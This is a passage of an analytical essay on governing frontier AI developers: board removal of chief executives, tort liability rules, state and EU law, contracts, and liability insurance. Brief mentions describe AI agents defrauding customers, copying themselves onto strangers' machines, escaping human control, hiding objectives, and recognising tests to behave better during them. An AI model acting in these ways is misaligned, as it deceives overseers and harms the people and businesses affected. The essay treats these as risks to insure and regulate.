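The need for secrecy limited how much the board could prepare. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". If the directors had consulted Microsoft or interviewed a dozen employees, Altman would probably have heard of it and organized his defense earlier. Preparing a stronger case might have prevented the employees' revolt, but Microsoft would still have been free to hire everyone, and the board would have had little answer to that offer if the employees revolted anyway. The episode supports Tallarita's claim that legal power is not enough, but one hurried attempt can't prove that profit motives always prevail.

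Better evidence would also protect investors from overzealous directors, because directors who have to prove their case are less likely to damage a company over a misunderstanding. Fried and Reiter (2026) stress the danger of such directors in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

### Why Hewlett-Packard and McDonald's did not take their chief executives back

In August 2010 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard forced out its successful chief executive, Mark Hurd, after outside lawyers investigated his relationship with a contractor and the board found inaccurate expense reports. The finance chief took over the same day. The shares fell about 8 percent on the next trading day. Larry Ellison, who ran the software company Oracle, publicly attacked the decision and hired Hurd a month later.

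Ellison played much the same role as Nadella, but Oracle could not hire all of Hewlett-Packard's employees, who numbered about 300,000. Few of those employees had fortunes that depended on Hurd. The company also had established products and revenue, so it did not need new investment that month. Unhappy stockholders could sell their shares or wait for the next election of directors, but selling did not stop the company's work.

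The McDonald's case suggests that a dismissal can stand even if the investigation behind it was poor. The board removed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in November 2019 over a relationship with an employee and named a successor from inside the company at the same time. In 2020 it discovered that its first inquiry had missed relationships with three other employees. McDonald's then sued Easterbrook, who eventually returned more than $105 million in cash and stock. The dismissal stood because the board could state a simple reason and had a successor ready, and because the business did not depend on a few hundred people who might leave together.

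Employees can defeat an ordinary company's board without owning its stock. Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, fired its president, Arthur T. Demoulas, in 2014. Workers protested, customers stayed away, and within weeks the relatives who opposed him agreed to sell him their majority stake. So OpenAI's employees might still have revolted if they had been paid entirely in cash.

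### What a designer would change

Before a board removes a chief executive, it should have an interim replacement who has agreed to serve and to defend the decision to the staff. OpenAI's directors had chosen Murati but had not secured her support. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to address succession in their governance guidelines. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, has no such rule. OpenAI adopted new guidelines in March 2024 but did not mention succession when it announced them. Anthropic has several co-founders who could step in for Dario Amodei, but they may be too close to him to replace him against his will. The trust's directors would therefore need a candidate from outside that group.

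Directors should also have their own lawyers before they act. Lawyers who answered only to the board could have quietly interviewed Sutskever's witnesses, checked the memo's claims and prepared an account for employees. WilmerHale did this kind of work, but only three weeks after the dismissal. The OpenAI Foundation's right to the resources it reasonably needs should cover independent counsel. Anthropic could grant its safety committee the same right.

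Evidence has to reach the directors without passing through the chief executive. In 2024, OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors and adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Sutskever's memo already contained many allegations, so these channels help only if somebody investigates the reports.

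A board can't always wait for a share sale to close, but the company can put less money at risk on any one date by holding small, regular sales. OpenAI has moved towards holding sales more often. The company could also seek buyers who agree to complete a purchase even if the chief executive leaves, though they would probably ask for a lower price.

Anthropic's employees can sell their shares on the stock market once any restrictions end, so they don't depend on a single buyer to cash out. But they would also see the effect of a dismissal on their wealth within minutes. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing employees and co-founders together to overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's structure may also give employees formally the kind of power that OpenAI's staff used informally.

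*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* proposes giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. But stock usually vests over a few years, and some dangers may take longer to appear. Whoever measures safety would also control employees' pay. The chapter suggests giving that job to an outside body like Anthropic's trust.

Terms with partners are the hardest to fix. A contract could bar a partner from hiring more than a few of the company's employees for a year after a change of chief executive, but American antitrust law restricts such agreements. California also refuses to enforce most clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. A partner's promise to keep supplying computing for a year after any change of leadership would be easier to defend, and would at least prevent the partner from shutting down the company's work.

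OpenAI has reduced its dependence on Microsoft by buying computing from other suppliers, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on that business in the 2025 restructuring. Anthropic buys computing from both Amazon and Google. Neither developer appears to have a published agreement that would stop a partner from offering jobs to its whole staff. Each now employs thousands of people, so such an offer would cost far more than in 2023, but a partner might need only the few hundred researchers who know how to build the next model.

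## Deciding when developers must pay for harm

If a developer's directors can't or won't delay a release, the prospect of paying for the damage may still make the company wait. In the United States, the company would be liable mainly under tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which people sue those who injure them. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a primer from the research organisation RAND, explains that these rules already apply to AI developers, even if no legislature ever passes a law specific to them. Each state has its own tort law, so one disaster could lead to suits in many courts under different rules.

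| Rule | What an injured person must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer had a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury | The evidence of carelessness is inside the company |
| Product liability | The model is a product, it had a defect, and the defect caused the injury | It may not cover models that the developer never sold |
| Strict liability | The developer carried on an abnormally dangerous activity, and its danger caused the injury | Courts may not accept that AI development is such an activity |

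### What an injured person must prove

Negligence turns on what a reasonable developer would have done. The American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula in 1947: a defendant is careless if

cost of the precaution < chance of harm × size of the harm.

For the imaginary model from the first section, 90 more days of tests would cost $4 billion in lost profit and benefit. If the chance of a flaw is 20 percent, the expected harm is $8 billion, which is more than the cost of waiting, so releasing today is negligent. The expected harm falls to $2 billion if the chance is 5 percent, and the company then owes nothing even if the disaster happens. A company that could pay in full and expected courts to apply the formula accurately would therefore wait exactly when the public would want it to.

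Under strict liability, the same company would pay for the disaster however careful it had been, so it would wait too often, like any company that bears all of the harm but receives only part of the benefit. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends a negligence rule partly for this reason. Under it, courts can consider benefits to other people when deciding what care was reasonable, whereas stricter rules may lead developers to withhold useful abilities.

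Juries don't have reliable figures for the formula, so they look for other signs of carelessness. According to the RAND primer, they give much weight to what the rest of the industry does. If most developers attack their own models to find weaknesses before release, skipping this step is strong evidence that a developer was careless.

Negligence law can also discourage a developer from looking for danger, because a test report that put the chance of a flaw at 20 percent would be the victims' strongest evidence. Ramakrishnan considers this effect especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover new risks. Industry custom partly offsets this effect for familiar tests, but not for dangers so new that nobody tests for them yet.

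Some victims have no claim in negligence. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer has lost only money, and negligence law covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would break the law if a person did them. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a model's plainly flawed behavior, without further evidence of what went wrong inside the company.

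Product liability focuses on the model rather than its maker's conduct. A victim can argue that a safer design was available, that the model was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that the developer failed to warn of a danger. But courts first have to decide whether a model is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly settled this question for software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company she had sued after her son's suicide. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

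This rule also requires a sale or other commercial distribution. Hugging Face would probably have no product liability claim over the July break-in, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. Negligence does cover internal testing and the theft of a poorly guarded model.

Strict liability is the oldest legal answer to activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and he thinks frontier AI development belongs with them. It is uncommon, since only a handful of companies do it, and none can guarantee that its models are safe. But a judge might hesitate to apply the same rule to dynamite and to an office assistant that drafts letters, which seems much less dangerous. In Ramakrishnan's view, only negligence clearly applies to AI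 developers at present.

The practical case for strict liability is that victims would not have to reconstruct a company's decisions. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that insurers and companies would have less to gain from shifting blame and more from preventing harm. He points to workplace accidents, for which American states made employers clearly liable in the 1910s. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though factories changed in many other ways in those years, so liability can't explain the whole decline. Identifying the responsible company will also often be much harder for people harmed by AI than it was for injured workers, who knew whose factory they had been in.

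### When someone else stands between the model and the harm

All three rules require the victim to prove causation. The victim must show that the injury would not have happened without the developer's conduct or product, and that the connection is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible.

Suppose a small software firm builds a coding assistant on a developer's model and switches off one of its safeguards. A criminal then uses the assistant to break into a hospital's computers. The criminal has disappeared. The developer blames the software firm and adds that the criminal could have used a competitor's model.

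The last point can defeat the hospital's claim even if the model does real damage. Suppose that criminals attempt 300 such attacks, and that 180 succeed with the model's help, when 120 would have succeeded without it. The model accounts for 60 of the 180 successful attacks, or one in three. A victim normally has to prove that the attack would probably have failed without the model, so if these figures are the only evidence, all 180 victims lose and the developer pays nothing for the 60 extra attacks. If only 60 attacks would have succeeded without the model, it accounts for two in three, and the developer might have to pay for all 180. Better evidence about individual attacks, such as the criminals' conversations with the model, could bring liability closer to the harm the model caused, but the developer usually holds those records.

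Most American courts will hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's reasonably foreseeable wrongdoing, though the RAND primer calls foreseeability a pliable concept. Developers publicly discuss the misuse of their models and build safeguards against it, which makes it difficult to argue later that nobody could have expected it. But many of the worst misuses have never happened before. Some courts may refuse to impose liability even for foreseeable misuse, as some have for guns. Abungu (2026) argues that courts should use clear rules that favor victims to decide whether developers owe a duty, and consider the details of each case only when they turn to carelessness and causation.

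A manufacturer can be liable even when the user made a mistake. Econofact reports that a Florida jury in 2025 found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot software, and awarded the victims more than $240 million. A California statute also bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### The judgment-proof problem

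Even a perfect rule about fault and causation can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, or $10 billion in expected harm. A $3 billion precaution that halved the chance would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, so society should want the developer to take it.

The developer compares that $3 billion with its own expected saving:

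½ × 1% × (the harm or the most the firm can lose, whichever is less).

A firm that can lose only $131 billion, about the cash that Anthropic held before its IPO, declines the precaution because it would save only $0.66 billion in expected liability. A firm with $1.5 trillion in value to lose would bear the whole $1 trillion in harm, so it takes the precaution and saves $5 billion.

The richer firm also falls short if the harm is large enough. Harm of $10 trillion is not absurd, since Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

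| Harm | Society's saving | Saving to a firm that can lose $131 billion | Saving to a firm that can lose $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $0.66 billion | $5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $0.66 billion | $7.5 billion |

With $10 trillion at stake, both firms would pay $0.5 billion for a precaution, but only the richer one would pay $3 billion. Neither would pay $10 billion, although the precaution would be worth $50 billion to society. The richer firm would turn down any precaution that cost between $7.5 billion and $50 billion, even though society would benefit by more than the cost.

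Both limits could apply to a single company, such as Anthropic. Victims could take its cash and sell its other assets, but most of its market value comes from the profits investors expect it to earn. A catastrophe that turned the public against AI would destroy much of that value, and none of the lost value would go to the victims. A valuable developer may therefore have a strong reason to be careful and still be unable to compensate the people it harms.

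Its stockholders would lose much of this value under any liability rule, so the deterrent comes partly from the market. The deterrent also works only if managers believe the 1 percent figure. The RAND primer warns that some developers might dismiss a serious risk because of their own unusual views, and a manager who thinks the risk is one in a million will not spend $3 billion under any of these rules.

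### Weil's proposal to charge for catastrophes in advance

Nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so Weil proposes collecting them earlier in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts ordinarily award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would allow them when a smaller accident reveals that the developer had also taken a risk of harm too large to insure or compensate. He would combine them with strict liability, which removes the need to prove negligence. In his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he describes that need as the other main defect of current law.

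For example, the firm that can lose $131 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. It expects to pay $1.31 billion of the $10 billion expected cost, which leaves $8.69 billion unpaid. If the same flaw would also cause ten small accidents on average, courts could close that gap by adding $869 million in punitive damages to each. A precaution that halved both the chance of catastrophe and the number of accidents would then save the firm about $4.35 billion in punitive damages, on top of the original $0.66 billion in expected liability for the catastrophe. The total saving of about $5 billion would equal society's, so the firm would buy the $3 billion precaution.

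The scheme depends on small accidents happening before large ones. If the chance of a single warning accident were only one in 20, the award would have to be about $174 billion, more than the firm could pay. Weil accepts this limit, writing in a reply to a reader of the same summary that liability can deter large incidents only if smaller, more likely ones are associated with them. A developer would avoid the charge entirely if its model behaved well until it was powerful enough to do enormous damage.

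Proof is a harder problem, because a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. Changing that estimate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would cut the award by nine tenths, and experts disagree by at least that much. The award would also depend on how far the small accident and the imagined catastrophe share a cause. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice probably reveals little about the risk of an AI escaping human control, while an agent that copies itself onto strangers' machines reveals a good deal. Strict liability otherwise weakens developers' incentive to stay ignorant of extreme risks, but the scheme could restore it, because developers that wrote down honest estimates of those risks would supply the evidence for larger awards.

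Awards this large also face a fairness objection. If the small accident did $20 million of damage, an award of $869 million would be more than 43 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation are likely to be constitutional, and in 2007 that juries may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. A court might distinguish Weil's awards because they would cover risk rather than past harm to others. One victim would also receive a fortune for a danger that everyone shared, though a legislature could fix that by sending most of the money to a public fund.

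Any rule that charges developers for the full risk of a model but doesn't reward them for its full benefit may discourage useful work. For example, a model that finds flaws in hospital software can help defenders as well as attackers, but a developer that pays for every attack and earns little from each defence may withhold the model. Weil responds to this objection in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that the central problem of frontier AI is the risk developers impose on others, which liability addresses directly. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give liability a smaller role, mainly to fill gaps until there is proper regulation.

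An economic model by Chen et al. supports part of each position. Making developers of AI products pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can raise social welfare, even if it reduces research. But when developers can direct research at extreme risks, no liability rule in the model produces the best outcome, and regulation can do better. Weil's punitive damages would probably improve developers' incentives when accidents give plenty of warning, but they are a poor substitute for direct regulation when they don't give much warning.

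### The law in December 2026

American legislatures have mostly required developers to disclose risks rather than pay for harm. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, whose most controversial provision would have held companies liable for catastrophic harm, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 after legislators gave up liability provisions (Winshell 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). New York passed a similar law that year. On 6 July 2026, Illinois's governor signed SB 315, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

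These laws may still help victims. If a developer publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, a jury can use that framework to judge the developer's care.

Illinois also considered a bill to limit liability. Under SB 3444, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not have to pay for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, gives the thresholds for critical harm as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A careless developer could therefore owe $900 million for an accident that caused $900 million in property damage, but nothing for one that caused $2 billion. The developer of the imaginary model might also be legally safer if it didn't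 run the tests, since a company that knew of a 20 percent chance of a dangerous flaw would look more reckless than one that never checked.

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill for its other provisions, and both companies endorsed SB 315 (Miller 2026, *It's just a bill*). OpenAI's correction is welcome, but in its earlier statement to Wired, the company defended the bill's approach without mentioning any disagreement with the shield. Anthropic has been more consistent. Weil wants developers to pay for catastrophes without proof of fault, and supporting SB 315 does not commit either company to that.

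Some states have made it easier to sue over particular harms. California now lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. A Rhode Island bill, S0358, would go further by making developers liable to injured non-users if the AI's conduct would count as negligence or intentional wrongdoing in a human. Under the bill, a developer could have to pay even after taking considerable care, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*.

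Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue developers based on product liability. A bipartisan group of senators has called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, partly in response to hacking by AI agents (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A bipartisan House proposal would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This proposal would threaten a law like Rhode Island's, but perhaps not ordinary negligence law, which applies to everyone. None of these proposals appears to have passed.

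Judges may therefore shape the law more than legislators do. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the common law often influence courts, has begun a project on civil liability for AI. Ramakrishnan is one of the project's leaders.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or its causal link to the injury when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A developer whose defective model forms part of another company's product can be liable alongside that company, and a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the developer owes the victim.

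The directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim under it, so a hospital or a company like Hugging Face can't. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make claims based on fault easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by AI in Europe still depend on each country's own rules.

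### How contracts move the loss

Liability law determines who owes the victim money, but developers, customers and suppliers can agree by contract who bears the cost. A contract can cap how much a customer can claim. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2024, for example, set the cap at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. A contract can also include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Developers commonly ask business customers for an indemnity in return, covering claims that arise from the customer's own use.

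Suppose the software firm with the coding assistant pays the developer $2 million a year, and its contract caps claims at one year's fees. A flaw in the model costs the firm $20 million and outsiders $30 million. The firm can recover only $2 million of its own loss. The outsiders never signed the contract, so the cap does not bind them, and they win their $30 million from the developer. If the firm has promised to cover such claims, the developer can recover the $30 million from the firm. But if the firm has only $10 million left, it goes bankrupt and the developer bears the other $20 million.

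Contract terms that cap a developer's liability make sense for risks the customer controls, such as switching off a safeguard. They work badly for a flaw inside the model, because the loss falls on a customer that could not have found or repaired it. A large bank can negotiate a higher cap or demand evidence of testing, but a small firm usually must accept the standard terms. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a cap, especially after gross negligence, and the EU's Product Liability Directive does not let a company limit by contract what it owes an injured person.

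A contract can sometimes limit a developer's duty of care to its customers, but the developer owes that duty to everyone its conduct puts at risk, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. To pay strangers' claims, the developer can rely only on its own money, its customers' promises to cover them, and whatever insurance it can buy.

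## Buying liability insurance and judging whether it reduces harm

Frontier developers can buy much less liability insurance than they might need. This affects safety as well as compensation, because an insurer will study a danger only as closely as its potential loss justifies. The hypothetical model from the first section could do $40 billion of harm, but an insurer that can lose at most $25 million on it would be unlikely to pay for months of independent tests.

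### What a frontier developer can buy

Developers combine several kinds of policy, most of which insurers designed for older risks.

| Policy | What it usually pays for | Common gaps |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury to outsiders, damage to their property, and some claims such as defamation | Purely financial losses |
| Professional liability | Customers' financial losses from a faulty product or service | Physical injury |
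| Cyber insurance | The cost of a break-in to the policyholder's systems, and claims over exposed data | Failure of power grids and other infrastructure; attacks by foreign states |
| Affirmative AI cover | Harm from AI that the policy expressly lists | Low limits |

Affirmative cover is new, and insurers sell it mainly to businesses that use AI. Testudo, for example, recently launched a policy for companies whose generative AI causes harm, according to S&P Global.

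Most AI risk falls under older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent coverage. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that insurers mostly charge nothing for this risk and don't know how much of it they hold. They cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and questions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many underwriters are overconfident.

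Silent coverage can leave a policyholder in a long dispute over a large claim, even if it looked like a bargain. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that did not clearly address such an attack. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. New Jersey's courts sided with Merck, but the last insurers did not settle until 2024.

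Insurers have started to remove the ambiguity for AI by excluding it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause excludes physical injury and property damage as well as claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy. Such a clause would remove almost all the cover of a company that makes only generative AI, but little of the cover of a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails.

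Trout and colleagues concede that insurers may need these exclusions but object that the exclusions leave businesses without support. The exclusions also remove the insurer's financial reason to ask how a policyholder tests its models.

### OpenAI's $300 million and Anthropic's warning to investors

The only public figure for a frontier developer's AI cover is more than a year old, and informed sources disagree about it. Dey (2025), summarising a Financial Times report for Reuters, writes that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks with help from Aon, an insurance broker. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower. All the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's possible losses in court.

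Even $300 million would cover only a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement and less than 1 percent of the harm the hypothetical model could do. Aon's head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, said the insurance sector broadly lacked "enough capacity" for AI model providers.

OpenAI and Anthropic considered using investors' money to settle claims. By October 2025 OpenAI had raised $60 billion and Anthropic $32 billion, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). OpenAI also discussed setting up a captive insurer, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive keeps money for claims separate from the rest of the business, and it can buy cover from reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Unless the captive buys that cover, the developer still pays for its own losses, and no outside insurer has a reason to check its safety work.

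Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the copyright settlement, as Sellers notes, and the company had to pay part of it from its own funds. That may have been a better deterrent than a payment by an insurer.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic tells investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the possible "scale of harm" from AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes adds that Anthropic doubts the insurance industry's expertise as well as its capacity. The doubt about expertise is more worrying for safety, because an insurer with plenty of money but no understanding of AI could compensate victims without being able to tell a careful developer from a reckless one.

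Lawyers fill prospectuses with warnings to protect the company if investors later sue, so the passage doesn't prove that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. It does agree with what Kalinich said a year earlier, even though a broker normally gains by saying that cover is available. Anthropic may also have been slow to manage its insurance. It has advertised for someone to run its insurance program and build the function "from the ground up" (Anthropic's *Head of Insurance & Business Risk*).

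The filing also discloses that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities. General liability policies often exclude liability that a company takes on only by contract. These indemnities make Anthropic more attractive to large customers, but it could have to pay claims under them without help from its insurers.

Insurers are reluctant to cover AI partly because they have no loss records like those for hurricanes, which go back more than a century. They can offset hurricane losses in Florida with premiums from Japan, but this won't work for AI if both countries use the same model. Lack of money alone can't explain their reluctance. Insurers paid more than $50 billion for Hurricane Ian in 2022, and the world's reinsurers held roughly $700 billion of capital in 2025, so they could survive a $40 billion AI disaster, though not one that cost several trillion.

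### How one flaw becomes thousands of claims

Insurance works best when policyholders' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI agents, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a $10 million claim. On average, the insurer pays ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, $200 million is enough to pay them in more than 99.8 percent of years.

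Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and that there is a 1 percent chance per year that a flaw in it causes every one of them to make a claim. The average cost is still $100 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $10 billion, of which its $200 million would cover 2 percent.

This is correlated loss, and the AI market is prone to it. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of businesses' deployments. If those three had equal shares, a flaw in one supplier's model could affect about 270 of the 1,000 policyholders and cost the insurer $2.7 billion.

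Something similar happened with ordinary software in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion directly, and it expected insurance to cover at most a fifth of that. One company's decision can also lead to many claims, as in Anthropic's copyright settlement, which covered about 480,000 books at roughly $3,000 each.

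In November 2025 the Financial Times reported Kalinich's view that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss caused by one company's AI agent, but not a developer's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

Insurers can respond by excluding losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. This would make it easier to cover mistakes that a business can control, such as giving an agent access to the wrong files. Businesses would have to recover the excluded losses from the developer, if their contracts allow it. The developer's own insurer can protect itself with an aggregate limit, which is the most it will pay in a year regardless of the number of claims. With a limit of $300 million, 270 claims of $10 million each would leave the developer or the victims to bear $2.4 billion.

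The wording of a policy can decide who pays for correlated losses. Suppose a flaw causes 10,000 losses of $50,000 each, and the developer's deductible is $1 million per incident. If all the losses count as one incident, the insurer owes $499 million. If each counts separately, every loss is below the deductible and the insurer owes nothing. Leaving the question open would lead to years of litigation, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to define in advance which losses count as one incident.

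### Why the price could be wrong by a factor of 100

The pure premium is the amount that would cover an insurer's average losses, before expenses and profit. For a policy that either pays nothing or pays its full limit,

pure premium = annual chance of a total loss × limit.

An insurer that covers a developer for $10 billion needs about $1 million a year in premiums if the annual chance of a full payout is 0.01 percent, and $100 million if it is 1 percent. Two competent underwriters could easily disagree by that much about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

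Waiting for evidence will not settle the disagreement soon. If the true chance of a total loss is 1 percent a year, the developer still has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. An underwriter who initially considered the two figures equally likely would, after ten years without a total loss, assign the lower one a probability of only about 52.5 percent. The developer would also have replaced its models many times by then. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so last year's losses are a poor guide to the risk from next year's product.

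One proposal is to price insurance using tests of a model's performance instead of a long record of claims. An underwriter could charge more for an agent that ignores instructions in 5 percent of trials than for one that ignores them in 0.5 percent. This is a sensible way to price common mistakes by AI agents, because insurers can compare test scores with the claims that follow. It is much less reliable for a catastrophe that has never happened, particularly if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it.

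Insurers must also be able to pay the $10 billion, which raises the price further. If investors put up the full amount and want an extra 5 percent a year for the risk of losing it, that adds $500 million a year to the price.

| Annual chance of total loss | Pure premium | Premium including investors' 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 million | $501 million |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $510 million |
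| 1% | $100 million | $600 million |

This calculation overstates the cost, because insurers can use the same capital to back other, unrelated risks. But it also shows a weakness in the idea that premiums will make developers careful. A developer that made its models 100 times safer would save $99 million, about a sixth of its insurance bill, while delaying the hypothetical model by 90 days would cost it $1 billion.

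Insurance premiums deter risky releases far more when the danger is large and specific. The hypothetical model has a 20 percent chance of a flaw, so an accurate premium would exceed the profit from releasing it early. Premiums can therefore discourage a release that tests have already shown to be dangerous, but they do much less to prevent a remote catastrophe, even one that would harm society enormously.

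### What else an insurer can do

Insurers have other tools besides price, and each can fail.

| Tool | Use on the imaginary model | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible | The developer pays the first part of any loss | The developer pays too small a part to care, or can't pay it |
| Audit | The insurer's engineers repeat the safety tests | The developer chooses what they see |
| Condition | The policy covers a release only after 90 days of tests | A competing insurer drops the requirement |
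| Refused claim | The insurer won't pay if the developer switched off promised monitoring | Victims may get nothing |
| Safety research | Insurers fund better ways to detect the flaw | Competitors benefit without contributing |
| Lobbying | Insurers press for compulsory incident reports | They press for limits on liability instead |

A deductible would have to be huge to change the release date. Suppose the company expects to owe $10 billion if the flaw exists, its insurer covers everything above the deductible, and the premium doesn't depend on the tests. Releasing today gains the company $1 billion but carries a 20 percent chance of having to pay the deductible, so the company will wait only if the deductible exceeds $5 billion. A $50 million deductible, which would seem large to most businesses, would add only $10 million to the expected cost of an early release.

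Audits have worked well where inspectors knew what to look for. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company started insuring boilers in 1866, when explosions were common, and sent engineers to examine them. It spent much of its premium income on inspection, and many factory owners valued the engineers' visits as much as the coverage. The engineers could see corrosion and measure pressure, but someone inspecting a frontier model has no equally reliable way to find a hidden objective. Interviewing staff and reviewing past alerts would still reveal a good deal about how the developer handles problems.

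Refusing a claim punishes a policyholder that misled its insurer. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel the cyber policy of an Illinois manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but Travelers found that this protected only its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. The threat of refusal encourages honest answers, but Travelers acted too late to prevent this attack, and it could have checked the manufacturer's answer before selling the policy.

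Insurers' research has probably saved the most lives. In 1894, when electricity was a new cause of fires, they founded Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical equipment. American anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project in the 1980s to study insurers' files on malpractice claims. They found that better monitoring of patients' breathing could have prevented many injuries. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths, though better monitoring equipment became available at about the same time. AI insurers could pool their claims in the same way, but they will need many more before they can find such patterns.

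Insurers sometimes lobby for stricter rules because regulation reduces their losses without driving away customers. In 1983, the car insurer State Farm won a US Supreme Court case against the government's repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurers also campaign for limits on damages, which reduce their losses without making anyone safer.

### Standards that an AI insurer can use

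An insurer that can't inspect every client may rely on a standard and an independent auditor. Many AI companies, including Anthropic, are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors check whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and kept records. Certification doesn't show that any particular model is safe, so it would justify at most a small discount on the premium.

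AIUC-1, published in 2025, is more closely tied to insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, created it. Auditors review an agent's safeguards, and testers try to make it leak data or take harmful actions. The company uses the results when it arranges cover, which gives a business a reason to fix an agent before selling it. Underwriters Laboratories has a similar connection to fire insurance.

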